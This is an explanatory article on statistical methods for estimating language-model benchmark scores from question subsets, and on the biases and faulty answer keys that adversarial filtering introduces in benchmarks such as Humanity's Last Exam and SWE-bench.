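Such coincidences are common when there are few earlier models. With ten of them, a question can have at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of right and wrong answers, so many of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro must share patterns. In *Learning More from Less*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this case on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Fifty anchor points gave an average error of 14.4 percentage points, against 3.7 for 50 random questions. The researchers reduced the error to 3.2 by grouping questions according to the earlier models' internal activations, the numbers inside a network as it finishes an answer. They split the models into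 earlier and new ones at random, so the test doesn't show how well the method works for new models stronger than all the earlier ones.

Another approach is to choose questions by their content. *Scales++* (2025) describes each question by the cognitive demands it makes, so an evaluator can pick a subset of a benchmark that no model has yet taken. Using 0.25% of the questions, it reports an average error of 3.2% on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark results.

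### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who answered different questions. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which says how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(aθ − b)))

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability θ equals b/a. If one question has a = 2 and b = 1, and another has a = 0.5 and b = 0.25, a model with ability 0.5 has a 50% chance on both. A model with ability 1.5 has an 88% chance on the first and 62% on the second, so the first question better distinguishes the two models.

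Felipe Maia Polo and colleagues used this formula in tinyBenchmarks. A fitting program first estimates a and b for every question from the earlier models' answers. The evaluator then keeps those values fixed, gives the new model a small subset of the questions, and finds the ability that makes its answers most probable. With that ability, the formula gives the probability that the new model would correctly answer each question it did not see. The p-IRT estimate combines these probabilities with the model's actual results on the subset, each weighted by its share of the benchmark. A second version, gp-IRT, averages the p-IRT estimate with one from anchor points.

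Item response theory (IRT) allows for hard and easy questions, but it assumes that a question's difficulty is the same for every model, including models built after the difficulty was estimated. A single number for ability also can't describe a model that is unusually good at one kind of question, so some versions of IRT use several abilities per model.

### A random sample and a regression

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt asked how much the careful choice of questions contributes. They drew 50 questions at random and fitted a regression to the earlier models, whose full scores they knew. The regression gives each question a weight w, and chooses the weights to minimise

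sum over earlier models of (full score − w₀ − w₁x₁ − … − w₅₀x₅₀)² + λ(w₁² + … + w₅₀²)

Here each x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second part is a penalty that keeps the weights small, because results from a few dozen earlier models are too few to estimate 50 weights reliably. Statisticians call fitting with this penalty ridge regression. To score a new model, the evaluator puts its 50 answers into the formula.

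The researchers compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, which had between 277 and 50,000 questions each. They had results from at least 84 models per benchmark (an appendix gives 83 for six of them). Five of the methods were the random sample, two versions of anchor points and two of IRT. Nobody had applied the other six to this problem before. Two of these were a corrected estimate called AIPW and the random sample with a regression. A third searches 10,000 random samples for the one on which the regression works best. The lasso is a regression that drops all but 50 questions, and "double optimisation" adjusts the choice of questions and their weights together. Principal component analysis fills in the missing answers by assuming that a few underlying factors explain the whole matrix.

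In the first test, a random three-quarters of the models served as earlier models and the rest as new ones. The regression reduced the random sample's error by 37% on average, compared with 30% for gp-IRT, the best existing method, and 42% for the search through 10,000 samples. So most of the gain comes from the regression, and choosing the questions carefully adds little.

### When new models are stronger

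A random split gives the new models the same range of ability as the earlier ones, but developers often evaluate a model because they expect it to be better than all earlier ones. In their second test, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt therefore used the weaker half of the models as the earlier ones and the top 30% as the new ones. The table shows the average error in percentage points for all 11 methods.

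| Method | New models like the earlier ones, 50 questions | Stronger new models, 50 questions | Stronger new models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Anchor points, weighted | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Anchor points with regression | 3.6 | 13.4 | 11.2 |
| p-IRT | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Random sample with regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
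| Best of 10,000 samples with regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Lasso | 3.6 | 16.6 | 14.6 |
| Double optimisation | 3.0 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| Principal component analysis | 3.7 | 14.9 | 9.3 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The two methods that had done best now had errors almost three times as large as those of the plain average. The search through 10,000 samples did worse than the plain average on all 19 benchmarks. Only AIPW still had a lower average error than the plain average, which it beat on 18 of the 19.

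Increasing the sample from 50 to 200 questions cut the plain average's error by more than half, as expected if that error comes from random sampling. The regression's error fell only from 13.6 to 11.1 points, so most of it is a bias that a larger sample does not remove.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt conclude that these methods fail just when they are "most needed". They also write that a plain random sample with twice as many questions beats every other method, even when the new models resemble the earlier ones. Their averages contradict this for similar models, where 100 random questions gave an error of 3.3 points and the regression with 50 questions gave 2.9. The claim does hold for stronger models, where 100 random questions gave 3.1 points and the best method with 50 questions gave 4.0.

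### How a good fit leads to a bad prediction

Suppose a benchmark has 60 routine questions and 40 hard ones. Earlier models get between 50% and 90% of the routine questions right, but only about 5% of the hard ones. Their full scores then run from 32% to 56%, and nearly all the differences between them come from the routine questions. If r is a model's accuracy on routine questions, this rule fits the earlier models almost perfectly:

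predicted score = 0.60 × r + 0.40 × 0.05

A new model answers 95% of the routine questions and 60% of the hard ones correctly. Its true score is 57 + 24 = 81%, but the rule predicts 57 + 2 = 59%.

Accuracy on routine questions is a proxy signal here, and testing the rule on held-out earlier models would not reveal this. The rule can also rank two models in the wrong order. A model that gets 97% of the routine questions and 5% of the hard ones right has a true score of 60%. The rule predicts that score correctly but predicts a lower one for a model whose true score is 21 points higher.

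A regression can make this mistake even when the evaluator has asked the new model many hard questions. A typical random sample of 50 contains 30 routine questions and 20 hard ones, and the new model gets about 12 of the hard ones right. But if every earlier model failed a question, it can't help explain the differences in their scores, so the penalty sets its weight to zero. The plain average, which counts all the answers equally, is 81%.

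The example may also explain why the two versions of anchor points performed so differently with stronger models. Suppose the clustering program puts all 40 hard questions in one group, represented by a single anchor with a weight of 0.40. The new model has a 60% chance of answering that anchor correctly. If the routine anchors contribute the correct 57 points, the weighted version gives 97% when the model gets the hard anchor right and 57% when it doesn't. Both estimates are far off, but over many such anchors they average out to the true 81%. The version with a regression predicts the other hard answers from the earlier models' results, so its estimate is too low nearly every time. IRT was probably less affected because correct answers to hard questions raise its estimate of a model's ability, which raises its predictions for all the other hard questions.

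Zhang, Dorner and Hardt looked for this dependence on familiar behaviour directly. For each new model they measured how often it and an earlier model were both right or both wrong, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models with 80% accuracy would agree on 68% of questions if their errors were independent. If they actually agree on 84%, their similarity is 0.5. The researchers averaged the new model's similarity to each earlier model and compared this average with the size of the estimation error. Any sample gives a good estimate for a model that gets nearly everything right, which could have created a spurious correlation, so they first divided each estimation error by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the new model's accuracy. For almost every method except the plain average, less similar models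 had larger estimation errors. The correlation for the random sample with regression was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks.

### Correcting a random sample

Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) also uses earlier models' answers, but only to adjust the plain average. For each question, its regression predicts whether the new model will answer correctly, based on which earlier models did. AIPW fits this regression to the new model's answers to the sampled questions, so in the example it can capture the model's 60% accuracy on the hard questions.

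Let N be the number of questions in the benchmark and n the number in the random sample. The new model's average on the sample is m. The regression's average prediction is A for the questions left out and B for those in the sample. The estimate is

estimate = m + (N − n)/N × (A − B)

Suppose a random sample of 50 of the 100 questions includes 33 routine questions and 17 hard ones. The new model gets 83.1% of them right, which is 2.1 points too high because the sample is easier than the full set. If the regression predicts 95% for routine questions and 60% for hard ones, its average prediction is 83.1% for the sample and 78.9% for the other 50 questions, of which 27 are routine and 23 are hard. Those 50 are half of the full set, so the correction is half the difference, or −2.1 points, and the corrected estimate is 81.0%.

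If the regression is badly wrong and predicts 90% for routine questions and 10% for hard ones, A is 53.2%, B is 62.8%, and the estimate is 78.3%, slightly worse than with no correction. But a sample with 27 routine and 23 hard questions is equally likely. The model gets 78.9% of that sample right, and the same regression adds 4.8 points, giving 83.7%. The two estimates average 81.0%. The regression's mistakes are in both A and B, so they cancel over many random samples. A bad regression therefore makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it.

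This cancellation is exact if the regression is fixed before the evaluator draws the sample. AIPW fits its regression to the sample, which can introduce a small bias, but the estimator is still consistent, meaning that its estimate converges on the true score as the sample grows.

AIPW's gain depends on how well the regression predicts the new model's answers. At best, it removes a share ρ² / (1 + n/N) of the plain average's variance, where ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual results. On a much longer benchmark with the same 60/40 mix, n/N would be close to zero. For a model of the old kind, which gets 95% of routine questions and 5% of hard ones right, question type explains 80% of the variance in results, so AIPW could cut the typical error by 56%. For the new model, which gets 95% and 60% right, question type explains 19% of the variance, so AIPW could cut the error by only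 10%.

The experiments show the same pattern. With 50 questions, AIPW's error was 30% lower than the plain average's when the new models resembled the earlier ones and 13% lower when they were stronger. With 200 questions and stronger models, it was 2% lower. On ImageNet, AIPW with 50 pictures was more accurate overall than a plain average of 100, but the plain average was more accurate for the models least like the earlier ones.

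### Better selection and the same weakness

Bowyer and colleagues treat the shortening of a benchmark as a familiar statistical problem, in which one chooses a few good predictors for a regression. Their method uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It starts with the question whose results share the most information with the models' full scores. At each later step, it adds the question with the highest value of

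information shared with the full score / average information shared with the questions already chosen

This favours informative questions that don't repeat one another. The researchers then fit a ridge regression that can also use pairs of questions, because getting both right may be more informative than the two separate results.

They tested the method on seven benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using 30 earlier models and a tenth of the questions. When the earlier models were representative of the new ones, it beat every method they compared it with. They also ran a version of Zhang, Dorner and Hardt's harder test, in which the earlier models came from the weaker half and the new ones from the top 30%. The share of model pairs ranked in the wrong order can be calculated from the rank correlations they report.

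| Method | Error, similar models | Pairs in wrong order | Error, stronger models | Pairs in wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature selection with regression | 1.5 | 8% | 10.5 | 24% |
| gp-IRT | 1.9 | 10% | 3.7 | 13% |
| Random sample, plain average | 2.8 | 12% | 3.1 | 12% |
| AIPW | 2.4 | 12% | 2.9 | 12% |

The ranking was not preserved as it had been on ImageNet. The new method put about twice as many pairs of strong models in the wrong order as a random sample did.

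This test is severe because it leaves out the fifth of the models that falls between the two groups, and developers usually have results from the best earlier models too. When Bowyer and colleagues closed the gap by drawing the earlier models from the bottom 70%, the error fell to 7.6 points, still more than twice the random sample's error.

Models from an unfamiliar family were much less of a problem. The researchers held out all the models of one family at a time, such as Meta's Llama or Google's models, and tested the method on six benchmarks. The average error was 1.5 points whether or not the earlier models included the family. This suggests that these methods have more difficulty with more capable models than with models from a different developer, at least among families whose models mostly solve and fail the same questions.

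The selection rule makes the problem worse. If every earlier model failed a question, its results share no information with the models' scores, so nothing in the method favors choosing it. In the 60/40 example, the subset could contain almost no hard questions, and then even AIPW could not recover the new model's real score from its answers to the subset. (Makers of hard benchmarks, by contrast, often keep only questions that earlier models failed.) Bowyer and colleagues found that their subsets contained mainly medium-difficulty questions, and they advise against using such subsets for models much better or worse than the earlier ones.

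The final step, estimating the new model's score, can also impose a limit. Rubinstein and colleagues choose the questions on which earlier models disagree most, which could include hard questions that models get wrong in different ways. But one version of their method then estimates the new model's score by averaging the scores of the earlier models whose outputs most resemble its own. That average can't exceed the best earlier score, so this version can't predict that a new model will beat every earlier one.

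### How much random subsets vary

A plain random sample has no such bias, but an evaluator usually draws only one, which may be unrepresentative. In *Random Is Almost Enough?*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that most random subsets give small errors, but a few give much larger ones.

The large errors occur because models tend to fail the same questions, so an easy subset raises nearly every score. Let M be the number of models, σ the standard deviation of a model's results across questions, and c the average correlation between two models' results. For a subset of n questions out of N, the average error of all the models together has a standard deviation of

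σ × √((N − n) / (n(N − 1))) × √(c + (1 − c)/M)

Suppose 100 models each have 70% accuracy on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, and 50 of those questions are drawn at random. If the models' results were independent, their average score on the subset would typically differ from their average on the full benchmark by about 0.6 points. With a correlation of 0.3 between models, the typical difference is 3.5 points, and testing more models doesn't reduce it much because they tend to get the same questions wrong. Such a shift hardly changes a ranking, but it matters when comparing a new model's score on the subset with an older model's published score on the full benchmark.

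Ling and colleagues propose BestRand, a method that avoids the worst random subsets and takes little computation. The evaluator draws a random pool four times as large as the planned subset and runs five earlier models on it. A program then draws 128 random subsets from the pool and keeps the one on which the five models' averages come closest to their averages on the whole pool. The new model's score is its average on that subset, with no fitted weights. Over 44 text benchmarks and six subset sizes, BestRand's average error was 2.9 points, compared with 3.5 for a single random subset, 3.7 for tinyBenchmarks and 6.5 for anchor points.

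They also tested the methods with a time split, using older models as the earlier ones and more recent models as the new ones. BestRand had an average error of 1.7 points, a random subset 2.0, tinyBenchmarks 2.3 and anchor points 8.2. These results support using random subsets for new models, but they are weak evidence that the passage of time hurt the other methods. The main tests gave every method only five earlier models, and tinyBenchmarks was already slightly worse than a random subset on the text benchmarks without a time split. With hundreds or thousands of earlier models, methods that learn from past results improved, and BestRand was about as accurate as the best of them.

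### Where subsets are useful

The developers of these methods have good reasons for using question subsets. Rubinstein and colleagues argue that expensive evaluation excludes people with small budgets, slows research and harms the environment. They report that their method cut the cost of running MMLU by 99.3%, with an average error of 1.07 points. Zhang, Hu and colleagues focus on newly released benchmarks, which have few past results and for which fully evaluating many models would defeat the purpose of using a subset.

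Bowyer and colleagues defend a narrower use, by developers who test successive versions of a model during training, or who vary one setting at a time on a model that is not among the most capable. They need many quick comparisons between models that resemble ones with known results. In that setting, the method had about half the error of a random sample and put fewer pairs of models in the wrong order. Results on the held-out model families suggest that it doesn't require earlier models from the same maker.

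A developer can't always tell in advance whether a new model still belongs to that setting. A random subset allows a partial check, because the same answers give both a plain average and a regression's prediction. In the 60/40 example with 50 questions, these are 81% and 59%. The standard error of the plain average is about 5.5 points, so a gap of 22 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. A subset chosen for its fit to earlier models doesn't allow this check, because its plain average may not be close to the full benchmark score.

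## Questions kept because earlier models failed them

A subset chosen to fit earlier models' scores may leave out the questions that all those models failed. Makers of hard benchmarks instead keep such questions by running current models on each candidate question and discarding the ones the models answer correctly, so scores on the finished benchmark start near zero.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, is a prominent example. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report in *Humanity's Last Exam* that nearly 1,000 experts wrote the questions, with $500,000 in prizes for the best ones. The submission system tried each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also on o1-mini and o1-preview if it had no image. An exact-answer question passed only if every model failed it. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it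 right, since that might be a lucky guess. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human review.

A filter that keeps the questions earlier models failed keeps them whatever the reason for the failure. A model may lack the ability a question tests, which is the kind of failure the benchmark's makers want. But it may also have slipped on a question it usually gets right, or its answer may be correct and the answer key wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) adds grader errors, in which automatic grading software fails to recognise a correct answer in an equivalent mathematical form.

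### Bad luck

In his shash42 post, Shashwat Goel gives an extreme example. A benchmark maker runs one model on a large pool of questions and keeps only the 30% it gets wrong, so that model scores 0% at launch. A second model that is equally able, but whose errors are independent of the first model's, will score 70% on the new benchmark, the same as on the full pool.

Choosing questions because a model failed them makes that model look worse than it is. This is the winner's curse in reverse, and an example of regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one.

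Goel notes that real models' errors are not independent, and a short calculation shows how much this matters. Let m be the accuracy of both models on the whole pool, and c the correlation between their results on individual questions. The share of questions that only the second model gets right is then m(1 − m)(1 − c). The benchmark maker keeps a share 1 − m of the pool, so the second model's score on the new benchmark is

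m(1 − m)(1 − c) / (1 − m) = m(1 − c)

The second model scores 70% if the two models' errors are independent (c = 0) and zero if they fail exactly the same questions (c = 1). Mania and colleagues found a level of agreement among image classifiers that corresponds to a c of about 0.6, at which the second model would score 28%.

Models' errors are correlated partly because some questions really are harder, such as those that take more steps or depend on a fact that few documents mention. Developers also train their models on much of the same text with similar methods, which gives the models similar gaps and misconceptions.

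At a correlation of 0.6, a chart of progress on the benchmark would show a jump from 0% to 28% even if the models had not improved. The jump happens only once because all later models benefit from it equally, so comparisons among them are unaffected. But if the makers of every new benchmark filter this way, scores will shoot up after each launch. Goel warns that people will then learn to ignore large gains.

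The effect was small on HLE. When Phan and colleagues reran the filtering models on the finished set, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. They attribute these scores to guessing and randomness in the models' answers, and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. DeepSeek-R1, which was not used for filtering, scored 8.5% on the questions without images, compared with 7.8% for o1. The best model's score had reached about 40% by early 2026, and luck can explain only a few points of that rise.

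### Wrong answer keys

Wrong answer keys are a more lasting problem. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 questions in a pool have the wrong answer in the key, and the filtering model's answers match the key on 70% of the correctly keyed questions and 5% of the miskeyed ones. The filter keeps the questions the model failed, which are 285 of the 950 correctly keyed ones and about 48 of the 50 miskeyed ones, so the miskeyed share rises from 5% to about 14%.

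The share grows as models improve. If the model gets 90% of the sound questions right, the filter keeps only 95 of them and the same 48 miskeyed ones, and a third of the new benchmark is wrong. In general, if w is the original share of miskeyed questions, a the model's accuracy on sound questions and g its rate of matching a wrong key, the miskeyed share after filtering is

w(1 − g) / (w(1 − g) + (1 − w)(1 − a))

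The effect of earlier models' bad luck fades once newer models take the test, but wrong answer keys still limit the score a model can get by answering correctly. If a third of the questions have wrong keys, a model that answers everything correctly scores about 67%. A model can score higher only by giving the wrong answers in the key, for example because it saw them in training. As models that haven't seen the key approach this limit, the benchmark increasingly rewards contamination.

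### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

HLE's reviewers did not have to check a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. After the first release, the organisers paid people to report errors and recruited students to solve a sample of the questions. They also had experts audit two samples of 200 questions each, and they removed or revised similar faulty questions between the two audits. Phan and colleagues report a final disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public set.

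FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, found a higher error rate in chemistry and biology. According to Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, the company used its own agent and independent experts to check 321 questions without images. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, and the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025), a forum post quoting the company's findings, includes a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The answer key lists oganesson, but scientists have made only five atoms of it and predict that it is a solid, and published estimates of the Earth's noble gases leave it out.

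HLE's organisers responded with their own review in biology, chemistry and health, which found disagreement of about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question. Phan and colleagues argue that this difference shows why several reviewers and a reply from the question's author are needed, since in some cases one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer. They add that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can't easily verify. Their argument is reasonable, but a question whose answer experts can't confirm is still a poor basis for marking a model wrong.

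*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that, of 99 text-only HLE physics questions reviewed closely, 16 had an incorrect or physically impossible answer in the key. Others had more than one defensible answer. For example, one question about metal fatigue requires a maximum number of load cycles. The key assumes ten million, but one million is equally standard.

The broadest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers all 2,500 questions. It accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The revisions include corrections to the written solutions, which don't affect scores, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers. On the questions without images, the corrections raised GPT-5.2's score from 33% to 43%. On those where the question or the answer had changed, its score rose from 14% to 52%. The ratio of the two gains implies that about a quarter of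 the questions without images had such changes.

All seven models in Zhai and colleagues' results did better on the corrected questions than on the corrected benchmark as a whole. This would be expected if many of these questions were not especially hard and had passed the filter because their answer keys were wrong. But the corrections themselves could also have raised scores. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to find errors and propose repairs, which could have biased the new keys towards those answers, although human experts made the final decisions. Clearer wording also makes a question easier.

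The corrections raised scores on the full set by between 8 and 12 points but left the seven models in the same order, except that two tied models separated. The faulty answer keys therefore had little effect on how these models compared on HLE, but they made the models look further from answering every question than they were.

None of these audits measured how common wrong answer keys were before filtering, but a low rate would have been enough to produce the errors they found. If 15.4% of the 13,000 questions that passed the filter had disputed answers, that would be about 2,000 questions, or less than 3% of the 70,000 attempts (some of which were repeated tries at the same question). FutureHouse blames the incentive to stump models, which may have led contributors to write more faulty questions. A contributor who writes a trick question or makes a mistake will see every model fail and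 may take that as proof that the question is hard.

### The SWE-bench audits

SWE-bench gives a model a description of a problem in a real open-source project, and the model has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. In 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 of these problems. Engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems, with three engineers checking each one, and removed those they considered unfair.

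Its makers did not build it by keeping models' failures, but a later audit looked at exactly those. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem's tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentions, so a solution that calls the function anything else fails.
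- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for. In one case the original code change fixed three problems, and the model was told about only one.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that o3 often failed, which are not typical of the set. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of all 500. OpenAI did not audit the 362 problems outside this group, but their tests can't often reject correct solutions if o3 consistently passes them. Making a harder benchmark by keeping only the problems that o3 often failed would therefore have raised the share of broken problems from about 16% to 59%.

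The audit also suggests that models can pass broken tests by recalling details of the problems or their solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a new parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't specify, and the model correctly recalled in its written reasoning the software version that introduced it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro.

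OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. This time an automated screen examined the instructions, tests and model attempts for every task, not just those that models had failed, and flagged 286. Software agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of all tasks), while engineers, working five to a task in a separate review, judged 249 broken (34.1%). Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks in the same depth, so both figures would be too low if the screen missed any broken tasks.

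Some of these tasks have tests so lax that incomplete solutions pass. This was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents' for 4.1%. Keeping only the tasks that models failed tends to remove these, because models pass them. Without them, about a quarter of the benchmark is broken by either the engineers' or the agents' count. This is close to an outside estimate. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* estimates, from an audit of the whole set, that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

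Models can sometimes pass broken tasks. If engineers judged 34.1% of tasks broken and the best model failed only 19.7%, then at least 14% of the benchmark consists of tasks that the engineers judged broken but the model passed. The model may have passed some of these because the tests were lax, and the rest by guessing well or remembering the original code.

### Bias against the filtering model

A controlled experiment can separate the filter's effects from those of authors' incentives. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four existing datasets with each of 18 language models. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal representation of the examples, removed the examples that most classifiers got right, and repeated the process. Then they tested all 18 models on the remaining examples.

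Filtering the tests with one model made them harder for all the models. On one set of language-inference questions, where guessing gives about 33%, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After the researchers filtered the set with one of the strongest models, none scored above 45%. Filtering with one model could not have lowered the other models' scores this way if the models' errors were independent.

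Filtering also hurt the model used as the filter most. Almost every model fell several places in the ranking when the researchers used it as the filter, and none rose. The ranking of the other models also changed with the choice of filter. Phang and colleagues note that this may partly be noise, since small differences can reorder models that are all close to chance.

In two of the datasets, five people had labelled each example, and stronger filters kept more of the examples on which those people disagreed. No contributor had been trying to stump a model, so the filtering alone must have raised the share of doubtful labels. Disagreement doesn't prove that a label is wrong, though, and some of these examples may have been ambiguous.

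The models in this experiment are small and old by current standards. HLE's first results offer a rough comparison with later models. The similar scores of o1 and DeepSeek-R1 suggest that filtering did not lower o1's score much, and o3-mini, which is related to three of the filtering models, had the highest score, at 13.4%. Using six filtering models probably helped, because models from three companies had to fail a question for it to be kept.

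### Keeping the difficulty without the errors

The argument for filtering is that models can't be distinguished by a benchmark on which they all do well. Phan and colleagues built HLE because leading models already scored over 90% on MMLU. Suppose all models solve the same 95% of the questions in a pool, and two models solve 40% and 60% of the rest. On 1,000 random questions, their scores differ by 1 point on average, with a standard error of about 0.5. On 500 of the hard questions, they differ by 20 points on average, with a standard error of about 3, which is far stronger evidence from half as many questions.

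Filtering with several models removes most of the questions that a single model would fail by bad luck. In the table below, 5% of the original questions have wrong answer keys. Of the correctly keyed questions, a fifth can't be solved by any model, and each model independently solves 87.5% of the rest, which gives the same 70% accuracy as before.

| Filtering models | Unlucky misses among kept questions | Miskeyed among kept questions | Score of an equally able new model |
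|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 14% | 26% |
| 2 | 5% | 18% | 5% |
| 3 | 1% | 18% | 1% |

The share of questions with wrong answer keys goes up because every model fails them, however many models a benchmark maker tries. Phang and colleagues suggest combining different models to reduce the penalty on any one of them, but expect the surplus of disputed examples to remain. Running a single model several times removes occasional slips, but not mistakes specific to that model.

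Experts are needed to find wrong answer keys. Their checks are most useful after filtering, when there are fewer questions and a larger share of them are faulty. The checks need to be thorough, since many errors got past HLE's five-minute reviews and SWE-bench Verified's three engineers per problem. Someone who works out the answer without seeing the key is more likely to catch a mistake than someone who only reads the author's solution.

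Repeated sampling can help experts find questions with wrong answer keys. If a question is hard, models often give different wrong answers, but if the key is wrong, they may keep giving the same correct one. Zhai and colleagues had several models attempt each question eight times and used strong disagreement with the key as a warning sign. Agreement among models doesn't prove the key is wrong, because they can all make the same mistake. Deleting every question on which the models agree with each other but not with the key would also remove some of the best questions, so an expert still has to decide each case.

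## Benchmarks that agree because all scores rise together

Even when experts have confirmed that a benchmark's answer key is right, its questions may not test the ability it is named after. To support the claim that they do, benchmark makers usually run existing models on the new benchmark and an established one, and treat similar rankings as evidence that the new benchmark works. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera et al., 2024) calls this benchmark agreement testing and describes it as the most common way to validate a benchmark. Makers also use it to show that a version of a test that is cheaper to run measures the same thing as the original, or cite low agreement as evidence that a test measures something new.

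Kendall's tau is a common measure of agreement between two benchmarks. If no scores are tied, it equals the share of model pairs that the benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A tau of 0.8 means that 90% of pairs are in the same order.

Two benchmarks can easily show high agreement when the models differ greatly in general strength. In a school with pupils aged 6 to 16, a spelling test and an arithmetic test will rank the pupils in much the same order, because older pupils do better at both. The tests still measure different skills, and within a single class the two rankings may differ a great deal.

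Some recent work goes further and treats disagreement between benchmarks as a defect. *Benchmark^2* (2026) asks whether a mathematics benchmark should be trusted if it ranks two models in the opposite order from two other benchmarks. It lists such inconsistency among the main problems with existing benchmarks, and proposes building shorter versions from the questions that score well on its quality measures. But if the same shortcut works on the two benchmarks that agree, the third may be the only good test.

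### Two benchmarks modelled on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a popular reference because people supply both the questions and the votes, but rating a model there takes thousands of votes. *MixEval* (Ni, Xue et al., 2024) estimates that this would cost about $2,936 per model at five cents a vote. The substitute it proposes takes 6% of the time and money needed to run MMLU.

MixEval used a language model trained to find questions that people had written on web pages. For each web question, a program searched 18 existing benchmarks for the question closest in meaning, which already had an answer key. This produced a test of 4,000 questions. MixEval-Hard is a subset of 1,000, chosen mainly because models had answered them wrongly, with more weight given to errors by more accurate models. The rank correlations with Chatbot Arena were 0.93 for the full test and 0.96 for the hard one.

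Those figures cover models from the very weak to the best of early 2024. Ni and colleagues list Arena ratings for 34 models, and MixEval-Hard puts 94% of the pairs in the same order as the Arena. Among the 12 models that scored between 41% and 49% on MixEval-Hard, the two rankings agree on 66% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 43.0% on MixEval-Hard and Claude 3 Haiku scored 42.8%, but Haiku's Arena rating was 76 points higher, which means it would be expected to win about 61% of votes between the two. Sampling error explains some of the disagreement, since a score on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

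Ni and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.95 between the MixEval scores of models before and after post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model to be helpful and polite. They infer that people's preferences may depend more on the capabilities a model gains earlier. That may be true, but a test with answer keys can't measure politeness. Its agreement with the Arena has to come from something else that varies across the 34 models, such as general strength, which varies a lot.

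*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) presents Arena-Hard, a benchmark that takes its questions from the Arena. GPT-4 Turbo scored 200,000 user prompts on seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for expert knowledge. The researchers discarded prompts and topics with low scores and drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics. A language model then compares each tested model's answers with those of an older version of GPT-4. The paper reports a headline correlation of 98.6% with human preference rankings. Across 20 of the Arena's top models, the rank correlation was 93.2% and Kendall's tau was 0.80.

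Li and colleagues themselves object to relying on rank correlation, because it ignores whether a benchmark can separate two models with any confidence. Their stricter measure gives a pair of models +1 if both benchmarks separate it clearly and in the same order, −1 if they separate it clearly in opposite orders, and 0 if either can't separate it clearly. MT-Bench, an older benchmark of 80 two-part conversations graded by a language model, had a rank correlation of 89.9%, close to Arena-Hard's 93.2%. On the stricter measure, MT-Bench scored 26.6% and Arena-Hard scored 90.9%.

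Benchmarks don't always agree just because some models are stronger overall. When Li and colleagues took 250 random prompts from another collection of chatbot conversations, the rank correlation with the Arena was only 45.5%, and their selection method raised it to 91.5%. Ni and colleagues likewise got lower correlations when they mixed the same benchmarks without matching them to web questions. So a high correlation shows that a test picks up differences between models instead of mostly noise, but not which differences it picks up.

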